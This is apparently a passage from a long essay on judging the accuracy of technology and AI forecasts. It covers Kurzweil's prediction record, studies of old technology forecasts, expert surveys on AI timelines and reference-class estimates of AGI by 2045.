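Here N is the number of predictions, fᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and eight of them happen.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% for all ten | 0.16 |
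| Bill | 95% for all ten | 0.18 |
| Carol | 90% for the eight that happened, 20% for the other two | 0.02 |

Ann and Bill predicted the same outcomes and were right equally often, but Bill scores worse because he was overconfident. Carol scores far better than Ann, whose calibration is perfect, because Carol could tell which events would fail. Ten events are too few to judge anyone's calibration. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance, exactly eight will happen only about 30 per cent of the time.

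Neither measure works for Kurzweil, because he gives dates without probabilities and the result would depend heavily on the probabilities an assessor filled in. If half of a forecaster's statements come true, the Brier score is 0.26 if each was given a probability of 60 per cent, and 0.41 if each was given 90 per cent. The first score is about as good as that from giving every statement a probability of 50 per cent, and the second is much worse. For Kurzweil, an assessor can measure only the share of statements that came true.

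### What independent raters found

Armstrong, who helped devise the scheme described earlier for sorting AI predictions, organised two assessments of the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He recruited eighteen volunteers from LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future to rate them, and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated between 10 and all 172, for a total of 531 verdicts. Armstrong told them to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have and to give no benefit of the doubt, but not to mark a statement down for being trivial. A prediction still counted if it came true by the end of 2011.

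*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) covers 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. This time 34 of 46 volunteers sent in ratings, 24 of them for every statement, for a total of 3,078 ratings. The percentages for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
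|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The share of favourable verdicts fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those twenty years ahead. One volunteer supplied almost a third of the verdicts for 2009, but giving every rater equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

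The choice of raters made more difference. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated only 30 per cent of the 2009 statements true or weakly true, and 57 per cent false or weakly false. These volunteers picked which statements to rate, so their result is less reliable. Still, the 12-point gap between two groups of amateurs suggests that the first group's 42 per cent is only approximate.

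For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong also measured how much the raters disagreed about each statement. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation would be 2 if half the raters chose each extreme and 1.4 if they spread evenly over all five answers. The average standard deviation was 0.97, so the raters agreed moderately well. They disagreed most over whether a student's lack of a computer is "rarely an issue" (1.7), where the answer depends on which student a rater has in mind.

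All 34 sets of ratings matched on only five statements. These were all false and concerned virtual reality, such as the claim that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The statement with the best average rating, 1.3, was that a human underclass would still be an issue. More than 46 per cent of raters could not decide about the claim that scientists now fully recognise the brain's many specialised regions, which was hardly a prediction because it was already common knowledge in 1999.

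### How Kurzweil got 86 per cent

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up his 86 per cent. In January 2010 he had counted only 108 and rated 102 of them (94 per cent) correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

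One book therefore contains 108, 147 or 172 predictions for 2009, depending on where the assessor divides the sentences. This explains only a small part of the gap between the scores of 86 and 42 per cent, most of which comes from how people read particular words. Even if all 25 extra statements in Armstrong's list were failures, 127 hits out of 172 would still give a score of 74 per cent.

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but few readers in 1999 would have counted a phone in a pocket as embedded in the jacket.

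Another prediction was that "cables are disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would use wireless connections. Kurzweil marked it correct because he hadn't said cables would be gone. Armstrong, in a trial run, called it weakly true. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu called it false, since cables were still far from disappearing in 2022. Each verdict is defensible, because the direction was right but most displays still had a cable.

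The third case is harder to defend. Kurzweil predicted that people would create the majority of text by dictating to a computer. He concedes that they didn't, but rates the prediction partially correct because dictation apps had become popular in December 2009. A claim about a majority is false if most people are still typing. This prediction is not among the 127 hits, but its rating helps explain how he found only three wrong predictions.

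Kurzweil also reads some of his predictions more literally than others. He defends the literal wording of his prediction about displays in eyeglasses, which said only that people would use them, because some soldiers did. His prediction about clothing is correct only if read very loosely. IEEE Spectrum similarly complains that he accuses critics of taking his words too literally while relying on the exact wording of his predictions himself.

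The raters could be wrong too. They were volunteers with varying knowledge of technology, and they didn't have to give evidence for their verdicts, as Kurzweil did for all of his. An assessor could test this by showing raters his evidence and counting how many change their minds. His score should rise if they learned of products they had never heard of, but not if they only learned what he meant by "common".

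### Luu's review of futurists

Luu wanted to find out which methods of prediction work, and took futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid choosing them by their results. Luu graded strictly, counting near misses as wrong and requiring both halves of a statement with "and" in it to be true, and left out claims too vague to judge. For Kurzweil, Luu used Wikipedia's summary of his predictions with dates up to 2019, and found 4 correct out of 59, or 7 per cent. Counting three borderline cases as correct would make it 7 out of 62.

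The others on the list did about as badly. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, based on roughly half of one book. Most of the predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score. Luu then added some people remembered for being right. The software engineer Steve Yegge got four and a half out of nine predictions from 2004 right. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s that gave few dates but described the coming importance of the internet very well.

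Luu concluded that the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the worse ones applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. This is plausible and agrees with larger studies of forecasters. But Luu's comparison is weak evidence for it, because the worse forecasters were included for being famous and the better ones for having been right. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about eleven of them will get at least nine right, and people will remember those eleven. Luu replies that Yegge kept being right afterwards, and for the reasons he had given, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

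The groups also made different kinds of predictions. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead in his own industry and expected moderate changes. Caplan waits for someone to make a rash claim and bets against it, which is a good way to win bets but doesn't show what the future will look like. Even so, he came within a month of losing his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020.

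Kurzweil's speech-recognition forecasts are a counterexample to the finding about expertise. He founded a speech-recognition company in 1982, expected a voice-operated typewriter by 1985, and later expected dictation to overtake typing by 2009. He knew the field better than almost anyone and was still badly wrong, perhaps because he was also selling the product.

Luu's scores depend on one person's judgement, which isn't always consistent. Luu thinks the claim that people could give spoken commands to their computers in 2009 was technically true but false in spirit, and passes it. The claim that computers would be making art and music by 2019 fails for being false in spirit, although Luu allows that it may also have been technically true. The rule about "and" also produces a strange verdict on the statement that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". It fails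 because genetic algorithms weren't in wide use by 2019, even though neural networks were everywhere, which few people in 1999 expected.

Luu also criticises the use of Armstrong's totals. They are shares of verdicts, so "12 per cent true" doesn't mean that 12 per cent of the predictions came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each 2019 statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as true and 32 as false. The criticism is fair, but averaging pulls ratings towards the middle. With 34 raters, five votes for "false" keep a statement out of the top group even if the other 29 people call it true. The same happens at the other end of the scale, which is why 70 of the 105 statements fall in between. The median rating would be a better summary.

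Luu also objects that raters skipped statements as they pleased. This objection has some force for 2009 but not much for 2019, because the 24 people who rated every statement supplied 82 per cent of the 2019 verdicts.

### Partial credit and late arrivals

Partial credit can nearly double a forecaster's score. Of the 531 verdicts on Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, 27 per cent were "true". Giving half a point for each "weakly true" raises his score to 35 per cent, and giving a full point raises it to 42 per cent. A sliding scale that also gives half a point for "cannot decide" and a quarter for "weakly false" raises it to 48 per cent. An assessor should choose the scale before seeing the verdicts, or publish all the verdicts.

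Counting predictions that come true late as correct has a similar effect. Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two of the deadline. Counting these as correct raises his score from 78 to 86 per cent, and in his January count it raised the score from 82 to 94 per cent.

Allowing extra time after the deadline helps every forecaster, including one with no skill. Suppose each of a hundred predicted inventions has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any given year, regardless of the forecast. A forecaster who gives all of them ten years will have about 40 hits at the deadline, 46 after 12 years and 64 after 20. Most technologies don't disappear once they exist, so the score rarely falls.

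A prediction that comes true late is best scored as a miss, with the delay reported separately. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI system fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but argues that his own view of the future would be essentially correct, because his critics think passing the test is centuries away. This is a fair comparison, since a forecast that is four years out deserves more respect than one that is a century out, but the prediction for 2029 would still be false.

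A prediction for 2009 that was still false in 2019 is at least ten years late. Leaving it out of the average because its final delay is unknown would understate how late the forecaster's predictions tend to be. Chance events can also make a late prediction come true. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to happen at a distance by 2019. Neither was true that year, but both arguably became true in 2020, when a pandemic closed offices and schools.

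### Easy predictions and repeated ones

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can make a failed prediction score as half correct. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 drivers would be using intelligent roads, mainly for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements, and at least one rater marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil similarly counts as correct his prediction that a satisfactory artificial sense of touch would be "not yet available" in 2009.

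An assessment therefore needs a simple baseline forecast for comparison. Someone who expected nothing to change after 1999 would also have been right about local roads, artificial touch and the underclass. The informative predictions are those that differ from the baseline. Luu didn't sort Kurzweil's predictions this way, but noticed that the correct ones tended to be dull, such as continued economic growth.

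"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (Armstrong et al.) nevertheless calls 42 per cent impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific. That may well be right, but nobody has calculated what a rival forecaster would have scored.

Another useful baseline is what other people expected at the time. Admirers often praise Kurzweil for writing in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. But according to IEEE Spectrum, the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers on Minitel, a national network. Kurzweil's prediction was correct and ahead of what most Americans expected, but it required less foresight than it seems to today.

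Repeated predictions cause trouble in both directions. The five unanimous failures about virtual reality are really one mistake about how fast the technology would improve, and a forecaster who was right about faster chips could collect a dozen hits from that one insight. If n statements have an average correlation of ρ between their outcomes, they measure the forecaster's hit rate about as precisely as this many independent ones:

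n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between 105 statements is only 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between Kurzweil's predictions, but most of them depend on computing power, so a precise percentage for his accuracy greatly overstates the evidence.

### From gadgets to 2045

Kurzweil's record of predicting devices ten years ahead gives some support to his claims about computing, but much less to the singularity in 2045. He first gave that date forty years in advance, and raters' favourable verdicts fell by almost half between his ten-year and twenty-year predictions. The singularity is also a different kind of claim from thinner laptops, which a forecaster can predict by extending a trend. It involves merging humans and machines, which requires new medicine, new machines inside the body, and people who want them.

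His record in those areas is poor. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded an earlier set of the predictions thought Kurzweil expected too much from hardware and biology and did considerably better on software. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had postponed the date to 2029, a delay of eighteen years in a span of fifteen. Luu notes that Kurzweil started from the premise that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, when the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

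Armstrong mentions two ways Kurzweil might be right about events but wrong about dates. If everything comes ten years late, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029, would arrive in 2059, and the singularity, which he predicted in 2005 for 2045, would arrive in 2085. We can't tell from the gadgets he predicted which pattern is closer, and there is no reason to expect all technologies to be late by the same rule.

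Kurzweil's predictions about AI have been much less late than his others. According to TWiT, experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought human-level AI was a hundred years away. In 2010, scientists were still objecting that nobody had any idea how to build it. Models have since passed short Turing tests, taken over much of the programming at AI companies, and solved famous problems in mathematics. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI now looks entirely possible, and the estimate of a century looks badly wrong. Several of his predictions that failed for 2019 have also since come true, including computers that make pictures and music.

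Whether Kurzweil's 2029 prediction counts as a hit will depend partly on the definition used. In *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024), he defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can, and says he has neither revised nor redefined his prediction. But TWiT quotes him as requiring what an expert in every field can do, "all at the same time", which is a much higher bar. His bet with Kapor sets a third condition, that a machine pass for human over two hours. A system could easily meet one of these conditions by 2029 and fail another, so an assessor should write down all three now and score them separately.

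Kurzweil's reasoning for the date has done less well than the date. He told Science Friday that he got 2029 by using his chart of computing power to estimate when machines would reach the trillion calculations per second that he thought human abilities require. He was right that computing power would matter enormously, when many experts thought it wouldn't be enough. But computing got cheaper more slowly than he forecast, and heavier spending made up the difference, so part of his accuracy may be luck.

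If AI does reach human level by 2029, that one success would count for more than dozens of correct predictions about laptops, because so many informed people rejected the prediction. It would be a good reason to take his views on AI seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust his predictions about brain implants, where progress depends on surgery and clinical trials.

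## What the record of technology and AI forecasts shows

One forecaster's record may owe a lot to luck, so several researchers have scored sets of old technology forecasts by many people. The forecasts' success rates range from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in scoring rules, but across the studies, people predicted computing better than most other technologies. That is encouraging for the part of a singularity forecast that concerns the machines themselves, but much less so for the part about their effects on the world.

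### Old forecasts of new technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had occurred by then. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to follow.

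*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts independently rated each of 100 forecasts on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. The rule was strict, because a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business did best, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were near the bottom.

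Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that a responsible case could be made for each innovation being very likely, and that they probably shared this view of 90 to 95 per cent of the list. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, and he has a decent argument for it. Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have put the original hundred above 83. If they gave each of the hundred 92 per cent and 45 happened, their Brier score is 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50 per cent.

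It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a good result. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely these innovations were, so there are no other forecasts to compare it with.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four of them judging each one, and gave partial credit for near misses. Forecasts about sensing, communications and computing scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

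Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a tested prototype existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, even if no army had bought it. The rule is reasonable because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, but it is generous. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 would have scored far better if a working prototype, of computerised clothing for example, had been enough. Kott and Perconti also discarded statements too vague to judge and didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted.

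*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is at the other extreme. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those with longer horizons did. They excluded horizons above twenty years as outliers. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecast's method and horizon made a statistically significant difference. A related 2012 study by one of Fye's co-authors, as summarised in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), found that forecasts from quantitative trends got the timing right more often than forecasts from opinion.

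### Why 14 per cent and 76 per cent may not disagree

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000, listed in 1967 | Eight judges give it an average of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements for 2020, from the 1990s | A working system exists somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events more than ten years ahead | It happens close to the predicted year | 14% |

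Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as "close" if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. If the event happened in 2008, they would have counted the forecast as a miss, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a hit.

The two rules give very different scores even to a forecaster who knows nothing about timing. In the earlier example, each of the hundred inventions has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any year. About 64 will exist after twenty years, but only about 22 will arrive between the fourteenth year and the twenty-sixth. So the gap between 14 and 76 per cent doesn't show that army forecasters were five times as good as everyone else, and may not show that they were better at all.

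Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 has a forty-year horizon. Under Fye's rule, it would count as correct if the event came between 2033 and 2057. A critic who cites the 14 per cent figure against Kurzweil should also accept that 24-year window.

The evidence is thinnest for the longest-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite one of the few studies of thirty-year forecasts, in which researchers in 1981 wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care and predicted that half would happen and half would not. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would average nine, and would get 13 or more about one time in twenty. The press in 2014 praised the predictions Isaac Asimov had made in 1964 for fifty years ahead, though Kott and Perconti note that nobody had counted how many were right. The consultancy Arb Research later scored predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein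 for the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who concluded in 2022 that the record of futurists seemed fine. Choosing people famous for their novels is a sensible way to avoid selecting forecasters for their lucky guesses, but it doesn't work entirely, because Clarke is also remembered for anticipating communications satellites.

Muehlhauser was less hopeful in a 2019 review of long-range forecasting. Most old forecasts are too vague to score and come without probabilities, so they are weak evidence of how well a careful forecaster could do over several decades. This undermines both the claim that long-range forecasting works and the claim that history has shown it to be hopeless.

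Forecasts about computing do seem more accurate than others, because their advantage appears under all three scoring rules. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate, though they couldn't explain why from their data. People may be worst at predicting the effects of technology, which are most of what a singularity forecast covers. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technology itself, and expertise hardly improved accuracy.

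### Dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, and some were fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted dates to test two old jokes about AI forecasters. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the forecaster was likely to live, and 12 of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17 per cent would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after it.

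The other joke, that human-level AI is always twenty years away, fits the data better. Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. A date twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala call the evidence for this weak, and a cluster doesn't prove that people chose dates for convenience, since many of them may have looked at the same hardware trends.

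Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", which meant roughly that the date came from an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala had reported. An AI researcher who had built a model to get a date was therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

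The wide disagreement and the cluster at about twenty years survive, because neither depends on who counts as an expert. So does the test of whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes. Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation:

| Forecaster | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
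| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups look very different, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The table can't show who is right. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have come before their expertise. Psychology still gives good reasons to distrust expert judgement about a unique event decades away, but this dataset no longer supports that distrust.

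### A tournament and a panel

More recent studies ask people for probabilities in advance, which avoids most of the guesswork about what a forecaster meant. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about world affairs. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of them concerned AI results that forecasters had thought unlikely:

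| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

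On average, the superforecasters assigned a probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts assigned 24.6 per cent. Better language models contributed to all four results, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were evidently not pessimists about technology in general. Experts expected machines to be capturing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

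Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which favored the formulas, but a forecaster who departs from a trend should still have a reason.

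The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100. This may be the most useful result for anyone assessing a singularity forecast, because it means that a good record on questions two or three years ahead gives little guidance about whose view of the long run to believe.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. The experts had called the event likely, but 60 per cent spread evenly over fifteen years gives only a 4 per cent chance of it happening in the first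 year, as it did.

Something similar happened with the panel's forecast of the longest software task that an AI system would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The panel was surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

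The panel's date for AGI needs more careful reading. Headlines can fairly say that the median expert expects it in 2050, but that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the same median expert gives 80 per cent. Combining the two gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The overall chance doesn't reach one half until about 2057. (This treats the medians as if a single person had given them, so it is approximate.)

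AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote to the same article sets a higher bar, describing AGI as beating top human performance. Panel results are easy to misread in other ways too. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that launched the panel, pointed out that in one question, panellists estimate what share of the panel will choose each of several scenarios in 2030. A panellist who is sure that 30 per cent will pick the slow scenario should answer 30, so the answer isn't the probability of slow progress.

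### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed how AI forecasts had fared over the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

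Todd, who sat on the expert panel, also scores his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had given a 7 per cent chance to AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies.

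He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in benchmark scores in percentage points when he should have used ratios. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10 per cent is to 20, but he had been thinking of something closer to 12.

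The sample is small, and Todd chose it. Most of the questions concern the same few families of AI models, so the misses are far from independent. The company leaders' place in the ranking is the least reliable part, because they had made public statements rather than answering the panel's questions. Todd also agrees with most forecasters, who correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

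Another survey suggests that "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's predictions, made about a year in advance, of the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
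| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but expected too much on software repairs. They were an unusual group who came mainly through an AI newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Even they expected only about half the actual revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

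So Todd's conclusion holds for superforecasters, the public and most experts, but not for people who were already following AI closely and extending its recent trends a year at a time.

### Too soon and too slow

Earlier forecasters expected human-level AI too soon, while recent forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Some forecasters probably overcorrected, but part of the difference comes from when people score the forecasts.

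Until an invention exists, no forecast of its arrival can be shown to be too late. Suppose a hundred people each predict a different year for an invention, one for every year from 1971 to 2070, and it arrives in 2030. In 2025, 55 forecasts have failed, all because they were too early. In 2031, it is clear that 59 were too early and 40 were too late. By 2012, 15 dated predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had failed, and all of them had to be too early, however good or bad the other 80 were.

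Mathematics offers an example of how a forecast looks after the event. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. That estimate seemed reasonable for almost two years.

Old and new forecasts also predict different things. Those from the 1960s were about a machine that could do whatever a person can. Most recent questions are about a test score, and a system can pass a great many tests without being able to do every job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. He now calls this "way early", in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Computers did learn to read scans, and Hinton puts the number of federally approved systems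 at around a hundred. But when scans got cheaper, hospitals did more of them. Hinton was fairly good on the technology but wrong about its effect, as Wise would have expected. He also admits that he based his idea of the job on one former student, who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans.

Accuracy also depends on who makes the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad came true. The four misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. Todd's findings and the ledger's results can both be right, because people who volunteer bold claims are a different group from people who answer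 a panel's questions. The prediction about code also fits Todd's rule for company leaders. At Anthropic itself, the share of code written by AI passed 80 per cent in the first half of 2026.

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, based on comparisons with the brain, and how soon that much would be available. Her dates centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her assumptions have held up very well but that her original date was still about twenty years too late. That conclusion could also be wrong, because AGI hasn't arrived and it compares her forecast with current opinion.

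This record doesn't support correcting every forecast by a fixed rule. The early AI forecasts that failed could only have failed by being too early, so they don't justify adding ten years to every new one. Nor do the results from 2025 and 2026 justify halving every waiting time, because they measure performance on benchmarks rather than in jobs. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in general were too early about as often as they were too late.

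### How the choice of past cases changes the probability

A common way to use such a record is to pick a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the new one, and start from how often those cases came true. But a forecast belongs to many classes at once, which makes the choice difficult. One example is the claim that AI will meet the expert panel's definition of AGI by the end of 2045.

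If nobody has succeeded in n attempts, a standard rule, which assumes complete ignorance about the success rate beforehand, gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts as

m / (n + m + 1)

If each year counts as an attempt, researchers have made about 70 attempts since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and 19 more remain after 2026 until the end of 2045. That gives a 19/90, or 21 per cent, chance of success by then.

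But only a handful of people did AI research in 1960, so it is odd to give that year the same weight as 2026. If research effort has grown by 10 per cent a year throughout and continues to do so, the next 19 years will contain about five times as much effort as the whole period up to now. Counting each unit of effort as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the formula's probability to about 84 per cent. With growth of 5 per cent a year, the probability is 61 per cent.

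The failed predictions are another possible reference class. If the 15 expired dates count as separate attempts, the chance that the next prediction comes true is 1 in 17, or 6 per cent. But they were all predictions of the same event, and if they count as a single attempt, the chance is 1 in 3.

| Reference class | Record | Probability for 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Expired dates for human-level AI, as 15 cases | None came true | 6% |
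| Years of AI research | None of 70 succeeded | 21% |
| Expired dates, as one case | It failed | 33% |
| All of Kahn and Wiener's innovations | About 45 of 100 came true | 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener's computing innovations | About 80% came true | 80% |
| AI research effort, growing by 10% a year | No success so far | 84% |

For comparison, the expert panel's answers imply about 31 per cent, if the probability builds up evenly between the dates they gave.

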